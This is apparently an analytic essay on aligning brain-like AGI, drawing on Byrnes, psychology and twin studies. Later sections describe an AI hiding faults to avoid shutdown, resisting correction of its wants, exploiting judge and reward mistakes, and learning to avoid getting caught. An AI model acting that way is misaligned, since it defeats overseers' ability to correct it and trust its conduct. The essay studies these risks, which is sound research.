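A study reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology* measured people's own standards separately from their understanding of society's. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others on both. So psychopathic people probably know most of what everybody else knows about norms, but not quite all of it, which makes Byrnes's account slightly too simple.

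Psychopaths may know less about norms because they don't care what others think and so have less reason to pay attention to it. Over the years, they may miss a good deal. A brain-like AGI with no social drives could also miss a lot if it chose what to attend to. If its engineers made it predict human text anyway, it might learn norms better than a psychopath does, without caring about them any more than a psychopath does.

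People who think values come from culture have to explain how a psychopath can learn nearly all of a culture's moral knowledge but acquire so few of its motives. Heyes could say that some people are born less sensitive to social rewards, so the same hugs and smiles taught them less. That is a good explanation, but it makes an inborn difference decisive. Leibo and colleagues could say that a psychopath gives a different answer to "what kind of person am I?", though this describes him more than it explains how he got that way.

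A better test would use the method Smith and colleagues used with children on adults. Researchers would ask people what one should do in some ordinary matter, such as returning extra change, and then give them the chance to do it at their own expense. If people with strong psychopathic traits gave the usual answers but showed a much larger gap between answer and conduct than others did, that would be far stronger evidence for separating knowledge from motive than any number of trolley dilemmas could provide.

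### Telling absorption from reward

The children in these experiments took up simple norms after very little exposure, sometimes after a single action that nobody had explained. Their quickness may depend on social reward, even though it looks like absorption and nobody rewarded them during the experiment, because they all had whatever social drives humans are born with and two or more years of people smiling at them.

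To separate the two, researchers could combine several of these designs. A three-year-old first plays with a transparent box until she can show that she knows which steps open it. This should rule out the mistake that Lyons and colleagues found. She then sees a stranger touch the lid with a stick before opening it. Later, someone asks her how the stranger opened the box, to check that she remembers. Finally, she gets the box to herself, with every reason to think nobody will know what she does, and she loses a sticker if she touches the lid. On another day, the researchers measure how hard she will work to make a face on a screen smile.

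Among children who remember the action equally well, one could then fit a line:

F = a + b·S

Here *F* is how often a child keeps to the stranger's way, *S* is the strength of her response to smiles on a scale from 0 to 1, *a* is how often a child with no response to smiles would do it, and *b* is how much *F* rises with *S*. If children absorb norms without social reward, *a* should be well above zero and *b* close to zero. For example, they might all touch the lid 40 per cent of the time, however much they like smiles. If the wish to follow a norm depends on social reward, *a* should be near zero and *b* large, so that children who hardly care about smiles remember the action perfectly but don't do it. If none of the children gives up the sticker, that would mean norms picked up in this way have very little force.

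An experiment with machines would be easier to control, since engineers can give two agents the same world model and experience and leave social reward out of one. But their choice of agent would largely determine the result. An agent that chooses actions by their value will ignore the stick if nothing about it is rewarding, while an agent that acts on its own predictions will copy the stranger. The experiment therefore couldn't show which agent a child resembles, but engineers could use it to learn how much social reward the first kind needs before it begins to adopt norms.

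With children, the hardest part is finding out where *S* comes from. A three-year-old may love smiles because she was born that way, or because smiles have come with food, hugs and games all her life. Researchers would have to measure children's responses to smiles in the first months of life and test the same children on norms years later. Even then, a baby who responds strongly to faces may have parents who do too, and they may have influenced her through both their genes and the way they treat her. Researchers could tell which mattered only by studying families in which a child's genes and upbringing come from different people, such as adoptive families.

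## What upbringing changes, and whether it lasts

Adoptive parents give a child her upbringing but none of her genes, so researchers can study adoptive families to separate the effects of the two. The Early Growth and Development Study has done this for callousness, the trait that seems to matter most for whether a person is motivated by norms. It follows 561 American children, at least half of whom joined their adoptive families within two days of birth.

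The project's researchers asked the biological mothers about their own antisocial behaviour, including illegal acts, and asked the adoptive mothers about callous behaviour, such as a lack of guilt, in the children at 27 months. In one group of 334 families, they also filmed the adoptive mothers for three minutes during a tidying-up task when the children were 18 months old, and counted remarks like "good job".

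A 2016 study of adopted children reported its results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. Children were 0.16 standard deviations more callous for each standard deviation of severe antisocial behaviour in their biological mothers, and 0.19 less callous for each standard deviation of extra praise from their adoptive mothers. The link with praise was just as strong when the researchers allowed for how callous the children had been at 18 months, so it probably doesn't exist only because callous toddlers get less praise.

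Praise also changed how much inheritance mattered. The effect of the biological mother rose to 0.24 among children whose adoptive mothers praised them little, and was 0.01 among those who got a lot of praise. A child whose biological mother was two standard deviations above average would therefore be about half a standard deviation more callous than other children in homes with little praise, and effectively no different from other children in homes with a lot of it.

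This is good evidence for combining inborn drives with upbringing. Children at high inherited risk seem to have benefited most from praise, whereas they should have benefited least if they had been born unable to respond to it. They apparently could respond but needed more praise to do so. A companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), suggests that some of them inherited fearlessness. Biological mothers' fearlessness predicted callousness in their children through the children's own fearlessness, and positive parenting weakened the connection.

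The effects are small, though. Squaring them suggests that the biological mother's behaviour accounts for roughly 2.6 per cent of the differences between children, and praise for roughly 3.6 per cent. A mother who tends to see the good in her child may both praise him more and report less callousness. The children were only two years old, so the results don't show how praise affects them as adults.

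*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genes accounted for 76.5 per cent of the differences in the children's initial level of these traits, but only 43.6 per cent of the differences in how the traits changed afterwards. Experience could therefore explain much of the change, but that experience need not be parenting. Studies comparing identical twins whose parents treat them differently have disagreed. An early one found little sign that harsh parenting made a twin more callous, while *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* (Waller, Hyde and colleagues, 2018) found that differences in parenting did predict differences in the twins' callousness and aggression.

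### How little the family home explains

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. In the simplest model, genes account for a share A of the differences, the home that the twins share accounts for C, and everything else, including errors of measurement, accounts for E:

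A = 2(r₁ − r₂)

C = 2r₂ − r₁

E = 1 − r₁

Here r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. The correlations in this table are invented to show how the model works.

| Example | r₁ | r₂ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The home makes a large difference | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
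| Combinations of genes matter | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The first row is close to what researchers usually find for adults in rich countries, as Byrnes explains in *Heritability* (2025). About half of the differences between people are associated with genes, about half with the non-shared environment (E), and almost none with the shared home.

The third row shows how the method can go wrong. Fraternal twins share half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of such genes, so if a trait depends on combinations of genes, they will be less alike than the model predicts and the estimate of C will be too low. Byrnes thinks this happens often with personality, so he relies more on adoption studies, which don't have this problem and usually also find that C is small. By adulthood, adoptive siblings are not much more alike than two strangers. Identical twins raised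 apart are also about as similar as those raised together, according to *Myth*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

So knowing that an adopted person's adoptive parents divorced or had violent tempers barely helps to predict whether she will be anxious or cheerful at forty. The E half also doesn't seem to consist of parents treating one child better than another. Byrnes cites a review by the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer and a colleague, who could not distinguish the effects of such differences from zero.

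This looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise a kind machine, but there are exceptions. Byrnes cites studies in which the shared home strongly influenced people's religious affiliation and which political party they identified with, but had little influence on how liberal or conservative they were. People seem to adopt a group from their childhood surroundings and often keep it, while finding a place within it that suits them.

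The home also matters for things a person might otherwise never think of. Only about one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult, because she knows the place exists and what it is like. Byrnes thinks dishonesty is different, because no parent has to introduce the idea. By adulthood, people have had roughly 200,000 hours to try being dishonest, and they have continued or stopped depending on how much it appealed to them.

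If he is right, upbringing affects which norms people know and which community they belong to more than how strongly norms motivate them. In the queue example, a child can learn *p*, how likely people are to disapprove, at home, but her upbringing has little lasting effect on *w*, the weight she gives to their disapproval. Religious affiliation is not a counterexample, because many people who keep their parents' religion do so in name only.

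The small size of C doesn't refute Heyes or Millidge either. They think people learn most of their values from culture, and families in one town share most of their culture. C measures only differences between people, so if every home, school and television programme teaches children not to steal, that teaching could explain why hardly anybody steals without adding anything to C. Byrnes himself thinks children take more of their culture from people they admire, often slightly older children, than from their parents. He points out that most American women stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-twentieth century, which they can't have learned from their mothers.

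### Childhoods outside the ordinary range

A simple formula shows why C can be a poor guide to unusual childhoods. Suppose that raising the warmth of a home by one unit raises a child's adult kindness by b, and that homes and adults both differ by a standard deviation of one unit. Then

C = b²

If b is 0.1, the home explains 1 per cent of the differences in kindness between adults, and most studies would miss it. But if the effect stayed proportional at extremes, a home ten standard deviations colder than average would lower kindness by one standard deviation. Adoption studies can't test whether it stays proportional, because no adoption agency would approve such a home.

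A trait can depend heavily on genes and still change with circumstances, as height does. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation* (2021), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that Japanese people became three to four inches taller on average in about thirty years after the Second World War. Differences in genes may explain most of why one well-fed person is taller than another, but they can't be used to predict what happens when everyone's diet improves.

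The best evidence on upbringing outside the ordinary range comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. In the early 2000s, researchers chose 136 very young children in Romanian orphanages and randomly assigned half to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The other half stayed in the usual care. This is stronger evidence than any twin study because random assignment should have made the two groups genetically similar on average.

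At about three and a half, roughly half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with fewer than one in five of the children assigned to the usual care. At four and a half, the foster children's average IQ was about 81, against 73 for the usual-care group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged around 109. When the children were about 12, boys from the foster group showed fewer callous traits than boys from the usual-care group, but the researchers didn't find the same benefit in girls.

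Some of the children in the usual care later left the orphanages too, so these comparisons probably understate what a family did for a child. But an orphanage deprives children of many things at once, including some that a machine wouldn't need, such as adequate food. Attachment is more relevant to a machine. The orphans presumably had the same inborn social drives as other children, but the overworked staff worked in shifts, so the children had nobody in particular to become attached to.

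Byrnes's formula for a well-behaved AGI is suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience. In the Bucharest results, the two factors seem to multiply rather than add, so a severe lack of one leaves the other with little effect. This should worry developers who plan to raise a machine mostly on videos. Even with excellent drives, the machine might have something like an orphan's childhood, in which it sees many people but has no lasting relationship with any of them.

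### A chimpanzee in a high chair

Raising animals in human homes tests the opposite case, in which the upbringing is good but the inborn drives are different. In 1931 two American psychologists, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg, took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled both the same way and tested them regularly.

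At first, Gua was quicker than Donald to obey spoken requests and to eat with a spoon. But she never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate the bark she gave when she saw food. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months and published their account in 1933.

Gua's case makes it hard to tell whether she could not learn human ways or did not want to. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people and a keyboard of symbols, helps to separate the two. At eight, he responded correctly to about 72 per cent of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. Yet he used symbols himself almost entirely to ask for things, whereas small children also talk to point something out or tell somebody about it, for no reward except the other person's interest. Kanzi had learned a good deal of human language and used it mainly to get what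 he already wanted, as Byrnes would expect. But he was one animal, and even his understanding was no better than a toddler's, so he is weak evidence about a machine that could read law books.

Byrnes observes that attempts to raise wild animals such as wolves and chimpanzees in human families often end with somebody losing a limb, but studies of whether hand-raised wolves become attached to people have had mixed results. In the 2000s, Hungarian researchers raised wolf and dog puppies by hand and tested them at 16 weeks with their carer and a stranger. The dogs clearly favored their carer, but the wolves did not. In 2022, a team in Sweden reported a similar test of ten wolves and twelve dogs at 23 weeks, in which the wolves also preferred the woman who had raised them. Her presence seemed to calm them when they were nervous.

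Wolves can become attached to people even though nobody bred them for it, which gives some encouragement about what upbringing can do. But wolves live in packs and are born ready to bond with other wolves, and people who raise them by hand begin when they are a few days old. The carer seems to have redirected a drive that the wolf already had. These cases don't show that upbringing can create a social drive in an animal without one. A wolf devoted to the woman who raised it may also still be dangerous to her neighbour's child, so attachment to one person doesn't amount to following human norms.

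A machine would differ from a human child in its drives and its upbringing, neither of which would have a precedent. Studies of people and animals give some reason to think that both differences will matter, but they can't show how much.

### After the machine leaves home

Reinforcement learning engineers are used to choosing the training environment. In a passage he added to his introductory series in January 2026, Byrnes argues that this habit misleads them about brain-like AGI, because such an AGI never stops learning. Its developers can choose its childhood environment, but it will keep learning from the rest of the world afterwards.

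Byrnes compares the developers to parents, who can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them. After moving to a distant city, the child gradually finds that other habits and beliefs suit her better. Similarly, a machine would settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting worked best for it in the real world, given its reward function. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, developers should mostly forget about childhood.

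The temporal-difference rule makes the argument concrete. If an action really brings a steady value V\* under the machine's reward function, then after the machine has tried the action n times, its estimate will be

Vₙ = V\* + (V₀ − V\*)(1 − α)ⁿ

where V₀ is the value it learned in childhood and α is the learning rate. Suppose a careful upbringing has given lying a value of −1, telling the truth is worth 0, and the lies that people fail to catch are really worth 0.5 to the machine. With α at 0.1, the value of lying rises above 0 after 11 lies. From then on the machine prefers to lie.

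If the reward function makes even an undetected lie slightly unpleasant, so that V\* is −0.2, the value of lying never reaches 0, and the lesson from childhood weakens but survives. Upbringing has a lasting effect only if the reward function supports it, which fits the twin studies rather well. Someone who is honest by temperament but grew up among liars would have 200,000 hours to learn that she finds lying unpleasant.

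Byrnes calls his argument oversimplified and qualifies it in several ways. People from very different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas of a good life, and extreme neglect in childhood can have effects that last into adulthood. People might all settle into the culture that suited them best if they had unlimited time and experience of every culture, but human lives are too short for this.

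A well-brought-up machine would have few occasions to learn that lying benefits it. If it lied once in a thousand opportunities, it would need about 11,000 opportunities to tell the 11 lies it takes to learn this. At ten opportunities a day, that would take three years, or 11 days if a hundred copies shared what they learned. A planner might not have to lie at all, since it could work out from other people's experience that lying would benefit it. So the lessons of a machine's childhood may last for much less time than those of a person's.

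Byrnes also expects an AGI to take actions early on that it can't undo. Going to college is a mild human example. A 2020 adoption study he cites found that the shared home influences whether people get a college degree about as much as genes do, which is unusual for an outcome measured in adults. Byrnes attributes this to most people deciding about college while they still live with their parents, who may also offer to pay. Their parents' influence on their personalities may fade later, but they keep the degree. Similarly, if an AGI made a far larger irreversible decision in its first week of freedom, its childhood would matter a great deal, however quickly its desires changed afterwards.

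His last qualification is that an AGI may be able to stop its wants from changing. People can do this only indirectly, by avoiding a drug or a place that might change what they want. A machine with access to its own code could turn down the learning rate for its value function, or build a successor with the same wants but different learning rules.

### Too much correction or too little

This possibility is part of a wider dilemma that Byrnes describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He uses "sculpting" to mean reward gradually changing what an agent wants.

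If the reward function shapes the machine's wants too much, they come to match it exactly, mistakes included. For example, if the function rewards favourable feedback from people, the machine may learn that it can get more of it by kidnapping their families. An obvious remedy is to stop the shaping while the machine's wants are still good. Its world model would keep learning, so the machine needn't become less capable.

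If the machine's wants stop changing at some point, the wants it ends up with depend on what it happened to learn first, which might depend on the order of its lessons or a random number at the start of training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and worries more about what the machine's concepts will mean later. Suppose its developers have got it to want human flourishing, and it then invents a technology that would make people happier but much less like themselves. It now has to decide whether that counts as flourishing. A person would consider the idea from different angles and notice how she felt about it. For her, "flourishing" is partly another word for "good", so her social drives help her decide. A machine without those drives has only the associations that the concept had when its wants stopped changing, and some of these now favor the technology while others count against it.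 It might choose more or less at random, or replace the old concept with a better one that had no feeling attached.

Stopping all further changes in the machine wouldn't work if, as Byrnes expects, it learns to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest. He is more interested in stopping some changes and allowing others, which he thinks human brains already do. He imagines a supernatural being that offers him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy, peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to find out. He would refuse, as most people would. But an AGI that gets away with breaking small rules in a laboratory learns to break larger ones, because each success brings a reward and no penalty. This leaves open why people don't learn the same lesson from everything they get away with.

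In 2025, part of Byrnes's answer was that the brain learns to recognise people and react to their feelings only while real people are present. When they are absent, the learned reaction still operates but doesn't update, so people don't learn that hurting an absent friend has no consequences for them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* corrected the emphasis a year later. Byrnes now thinks that pausing the updates doesn't make anyone kind. By his account, he wouldn't harm aliens, for example, because his reward depends on whether he believes they are happy, wherever they are.

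Pausing alone produces something more like a phobia. If just thinking of a spider frightens someone, each fright can confirm the fear, and encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. A childhood reaction can last a lifetime this way, but the mechanism preserves bad reactions as well as good ones.

A reader of the 2025 essay doubted that inborn compassion does as much as Byrnes supposes. The reader pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. If the presence of real people were enough to teach compassion, slaveholders should have been among the first to learn it. Byrnes can reply that slaveholders had a strong motive to suppress their sympathy, but then much depends on what a culture encourages people to feel. The reader thought that reasoning and culture had extended compassion to people whom inborn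 drives had left out.

The machine might also try to stop the sculpting. Byrnes thinks developers should expect this, because an agent that wants something in the distant future has a reason to keep wanting it. Somebody who has worked for years on a nuclear disarmament treaty, for example, would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. Such resistance is the likely default but not inevitable, since people often welcome how their wants have changed with age. Whether it is good or bad depends on what the machine wants at the time. It could help a machine that cares about people protect that concern from a flawed reward function, but it could also let a machine that doesn't care about them prevent its developers from correcting it.

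*Notes on technical alignment* describes a similar choice about values. If developers permanently fix some of a machine's values, such as its opposition to torture, they rule out moral growth and may end up with something brittle. Otherwise, they can't predict what it will want after its view of the world has changed completely. Byrnes again leans towards letting change continue, and would trust the machine to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

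That trust would have to rest on what the machine wanted when it first became able to protect its goals. Its upbringing would therefore matter most if that moment came early, before experience of the real world had changed much of what it learned as a child. Developers who doubted the upbringing would want to delay the moment and watch how the machine behaved, but a machine that already wanted something other than what they intended would have reason to behave well until then.

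## Giving norms learned from text motivational force by design

A machine that has read most of what people have written will have the concepts of honesty, theft and a good life in its world model. An upbringing would attach value to these concepts slowly, through thousands of rewards, and might attach it to the wrong things. Engineers may prefer to make the connection themselves. They could set a concept's value by hand, use a program that has learned moral judgement from text to assign rewards, or base rewards on people's praise and complaints.

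### Setting the value of a concept

In 2023, Byrnes described the most direct method, which he considered a mediocre plan. He said he would suggest it if somebody published a working algorithm for brain-like AGI tomorrow and there was no time to think of anything better.

Byrnes starts with an example in which the coolest person you know tells you, at an impressionable age, that the moon is wonderful. You might start gazing at it, collect cards with pictures of it, volunteer for a flight there, and be horrified to hear of a plan to blow it up. The thought of the moon now has a high value for you, which is odd because the moon isn't a plan you could carry out or a state of affairs you could bring about. But people like and dislike bare concepts all the time, and he thinks a brain-like AGI plausibly would too.

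Liking a concept affects what people do because thoughts have parts. In a simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted sum:

V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the value of one concept in the thought, and each w is how large a part that concept plays. The thought of a moon poster gets some of its value from the moon, some from posters and some from white circles on a black background.

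To turn a machine into an admirer of human flourishing, engineers would go through roughly these steps:

1. They train the machine until it understands human language, perhaps letting it only read and watch at first.
2. They find the activity in its world model that stands for "human flourishing", for example by recording what becomes active when someone in a video says the words.
3. They check the result by studying when else that activity appears and what it connects to.
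4. They give this concept a very high value and set the value of everything else to zero.
5. They let the machine act, and let whatever helps people flourish gain some value of its own.

Without the last step, a machine that valued only flourishing would have to work out afresh, every time, that charging its battery would eventually help somebody flourish. A perfect planner could do this, but a real one probably couldn't. The step is risky because the program has no separate categories for means and ends, so the machine might one day decide that it cares more about one of the means than about flourishing. Byrnes expects a means to end up with less value than the end it serves, so he thinks there is a decent chance that flourishing will remain what the machine values most.

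The engineers could also identify the wrong concept. The video showed a person saying "human flourishing", so the activity they find might represent *saying* the words. Suppose they give it a value of 10, and the machine compares opening a free clinic with filming people who declare that they are flourishing. If the activity represents flourishing itself, that concept might make up half of the clinic plan and a tenth of the film plan, giving them values of 5 and 1. If it represents saying the words, the shares might be reversed, and the machine would make films.

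The concept "I am being helpful" is harder to find than flourishing. Engineers would have to identify moments when the machine is sincerely helpful, and they can't tell that from its behavior, since it might be helpful for some other reason. Many norms pose the same difficulty. Engineers want the machine to value its own honesty, which is harder to label from outside than honesty in general. They could find the general concept by playing videos in which people discuss honesty, but a machine that valued honesty in general might lie to make other people more honest.

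Byrnes also thinks the target has to be a single concept or something else simple or concrete. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he doesn't know how to turn a complicated aim described in words, such as what people would want if they knew more, into a machine's motive. So although the machine could understand a whole book of ethics, engineers couldn't simply make following the book its motive.

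If the edit worked, the machine would have little reason to cheat by fooling itself. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't agree to be tricked into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because he judges the proposal by what he values now. For the same reason, the machine might protect its new motive. Byrnes gives a human example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025): some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they want. A machine that wanted people to flourish might likewise rewrite its own reward function.

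Until it did so, a reward function that didn't depend on flourishing would gradually undo the edit, as it would undo lessons from childhood, and stopping the learning would freeze a concept that the machine might outgrow. This conflict with continual learning had become Byrnes's main worry about the plan by December 2025, when he reviewed his work in *My AGI safety research*. He also disliked that the motive would be unlike any that a person or animal has ever had. In 2023 he had said that he really didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. Three years later he was much more pessimistic about it than about copying human social drives.

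Engineers also have to time the edit correctly, after the machine understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to stop them. Byrnes hopes there will be such a period, and keeping the machine sealed off from the world might lengthen it.

### A judge trained on text

Engineers could leave the machine's values alone and change the reward instead. A language model can usually tell what people would think of an everyday action. So each time the machine did something, a program could describe it in words, pass the description to a language model and add the verdict to the reward:

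r = r₀ + λ·J(x)

Here r₀ is the reward for the task, x is the description, J(x) is a verdict between −1 and 1, and λ is the verdict's weight. Suppose pushing into a queue earns the machine a task reward of 1, the judge gives it −1, and λ is 2. The total reward for pushing in is then 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the machine waits. It needs no inborn dislike of disapproval, because the judge's disapproval directly lowers its reward.

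Developers of language models already do something like this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model on many examples of good and bad answers and use its scores to adjust the first. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an imaginary reader asks why the same thing wouldn't work for a brain-like AGI.

Byrnes answers that RLHF works because it is gentle. It selects among habits the model already has from pretraining, and developers often add a penalty for moving too far from them. The hybrid machine's formula for combining habits with values shows what the penalty does. Suppose that a bizarre answer has a one-in-a-million probability after pretraining, but the judge mistakenly scores it 5 points above any sensible answer. With β, the weight of habit, at 1, the model gives the bizarre answer about 0.015 per cent of the time. With β at 0.25, the model optimises harder for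 the judge's score and gives the bizarre answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

A learner that tries many things will find such mistakes even without a preference for them. If a judge wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, the chance that a machine comes across at least one wrongly approved plan among n bad ones is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

| Bad plans considered | Chance of finding one that the judge approves |
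|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

This assumes the judge's mistakes are scattered at random. A machine that learned which kinds of plans the judge gets wrong would find those mistakes sooner.

The imaginary reader replies that when developers train a language model too hard on its judge's scores, it prints something like "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. Byrnes thinks this is only because the reinforcement learning of that time was weak and made language models less capable. Human brains, which he also regards as reinforcement learners, have carried out moon landings and palace coups on the first attempt. A machine that learned that well would exploit the judge's mistakes competently. Developers couldn't solve this by limiting the reinforcement learning, because the machine would have no pretrained habits to fall back on and would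 never learn to do much.

That last point applies to a machine that builds all its behaviour from reward, but less to a hybrid that gets suggestions from a language model, because the hybrid would have human habits to stay close to. Its developers could use a judge gently and accept slower improvement.

Engineers could protect a judge in two other ways. They could penalise any conduct that looks very different from the examples the judge has learned from, but this would also stop the machine from having good new ideas, since those look different too. Or they could improve the judge as the machine improves. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in 2022 that this was the approach to reinforcement learning he was most optimistic about. AI assistants might help the judge spot tricks that a person would miss.

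Byrnes doubts that a weaker judge could keep up with a machine that keeps learning. If the machine has spent six months setting up a company, its decisions rest on what it learned in that time, and the judge can't assess any of them without repeating most of the work. This is a serious problem for judging whether a decision was wise, but less so for norms, since a judge who knows nothing about business strategy can often tell that somebody has taken money without permission. However, a machine that was clever about stealing would hide the theft in the part of the accounts that takes six months to understand, where the judge would be unlikely to find it.

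### Praise, distress and a paint shaker

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2025 that the next generation of AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Their book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", also sketches how people might steer such an AI. Many quantities in the world could serve as rewards, such as heart rate, exam results, profit, energy use and the number of people who like something. A neural network would choose and combine them to suit the user's request. If a user says "improve my fitness", the network might reward the AI based on her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. The system would then adjust the combination according to how satisfied she was.

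In symbols, the machine tries to maximise

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a measured quantity, while a slower process changes the weights w to make the user more satisfied. Silver and Sutton like this arrangement because a little human feedback can guide a great deal of learning that needs no people. In a podcast, Silver applied it to the old example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. If the machine also received people's signs of distress, he said, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

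A machine could learn norms as well as goals this way. People frown at a machine that interrupts them and thank one that waits, so the weights would come to favour good manners without anyone writing rules for them. This improves on Turing's proposal, in which the teacher's signals carried little information, because the machine could use everything else it measured to work out what people liked.

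But the machine gets its reward from the measurements. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the machine could attach it to a paint shaker, one of several examples in Byrnes's reply. Suppose the shaker registers 40,000 steps and a real walk 8,000. The user will probably notice and complain, and her complaint will reduce the weight on steps. Silver and Sutton's slower process would then have corrected the fault, as they say it should. But if the machine drugs her to increase her hours of sleep, she may not be able to complain. And if her satisfaction is also measured, the machine can raise that measurement by forcing her to say she is satisfied.

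Byrnes takes the proposal to mean that the slower process would choose from a range of possible reward functions with perhaps a hundred adjustable weights, though he isn't sure he has understood it. He argues that if all of those functions would make a powerful machine dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the range "a 100-dimensional snake pit". His argument depends on the claim that all the options are dangerous, which he supports with examples rather than a proof. Still, his challenge to write down a reward function that a clever machine couldn't exploit is fair, and the chapter's sketch doesn't meet it.

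He also explains why such problems have done so little harm. A program trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to score points by driving its boat in circles while the boat was on fire. When something like this happens, programmers turn the program off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work well, and to make a lot of money, until a machine can foresee that its programmers will turn it off and hides the faults that would lead them to do so. After that, programmers can correct only the faults they notice.

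One possible remedy is to reward the machine only for what it achieves in a short period, such as the next hour, so that it gains nothing from a scheme that takes months. Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind studied a method like this called MONA, in which the machine pursues short-term rewards and an overseer judges whether its actions will be good in the long term. They saw strategies that people can't understand as a danger, whereas Silver and Sutton see them as an attraction. Byrnes thinks both groups are describing the same ability. He agrees that short-term rewards would make a machine safer, but he doubts that a machine limited in this way could become an AGI.

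### What a punishment teaches

Relying on the judge or the user has the same weakness as penalizing lies. They can react only to what they discover, so the machine may learn only to avoid getting caught.

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the problem with a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal", "don't get caught stealing", or some of each. A few people learn only to avoid getting caught, but most also come to dislike stealing. Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed why most children learn the better lesson and whether a machine would.

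Alexander suggested that people might internalize norms by accident, because they start out small and not very clever. A five-year-old who steals a biscuit gets caught even when he thinks he won't. His brain tries both "never steal" and "steal when you won't get caught", finds that "never steal" works better, and sticks to it. By the time he is old enough to steal successfully, he no longer tries, so he never discovers that he could.

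An example with numbers supports part of this. Suppose a stolen biscuit is worth 1, a punishment costs 3, and parents catch 90 per cent of thefts. A child who can't tell which thefts his parents will discover learns that stealing is worth

1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7

and leaves the biscuits alone. A cleverer learner separates the occasions. It learns that a theft is worth −2 if somebody will find out and 1 if nobody will, and it steals whenever the kitchen is safely empty. The two learners can have had exactly the same punishments.

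Yudkowsky agreed that something like Alexander's story could happen with an arbitrary rule. A child who had learned never to press a red button might never discover that it was safe to press it together with a blue one. But he thought that people have a good deal of inborn machinery specific to theft and cheating. For example, people find a certain logic puzzle much easier when it involves catching a cheat than when it involves letters and numbers. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union tried to create a new kind of human being by training children, and failed. Both examples count against the idea that training can turn a child into any kind of person. But neither shows that an aversion to stealing is inborn, since people who are good at catching cheats may still cheat themselves.

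He gave a more specific account of how sympathy could have evolved. By his rough count, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which perhaps a tenth does anything, and a tenth of that describes how to wire the brain. All of a person's inborn tendencies would therefore have to fit into about 7.5 megabytes. Evolution could have saved space by building on existing abilities. If people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, a small extra circuit could make them feel some of what they imagine. This would explain why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his own foot.

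Alexander asked why engineers couldn't find out how evolution did this and build the same thing. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't work with anything like current methods, in which developers adjust an enormous network to reduce a single measure of error. That objection is weaker for brain-like AGI, because its engineers would choose its inborn drives directly. Byrnes gives this as one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

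### Why better detection isn't enough

Byrnes extended the problem of the punished child into a general argument about machines in *Self-dialogue* (February 2025), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, and then in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all the reward functions that engineers use are behaviourist, including those that rely on a judge that reads descriptions of conduct or a user who says whether she is satisfied.

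He argues that a machine can learn a rule from such rewards only by sometimes breaking it, and that nobody catches every breach. The rewards therefore fit "follow the rule" most of the time but always fit "follow the rule unless you can get away with breaking it", so a learner that keeps improving its predictions of reward will end up with the second.

The example of the biscuits shows how strong this pressure is. If a learner uses a single estimate for all thefts, its average squared error is

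c²·d·(1 − d)

where c is the cost of punishment and d is the share of thefts that people detect. A learner that can tell the two kinds of theft apart makes no error at all, so this quantity measures what there is to gain by telling them apart. With c at 3, it is 0.81 when people detect 90 per cent of thefts, 0.09 when they detect 99 per cent, and 0.009 when they detect 99.9 per cent. Better detection therefore helps a great deal, but the pressure disappears only when people detect everything.

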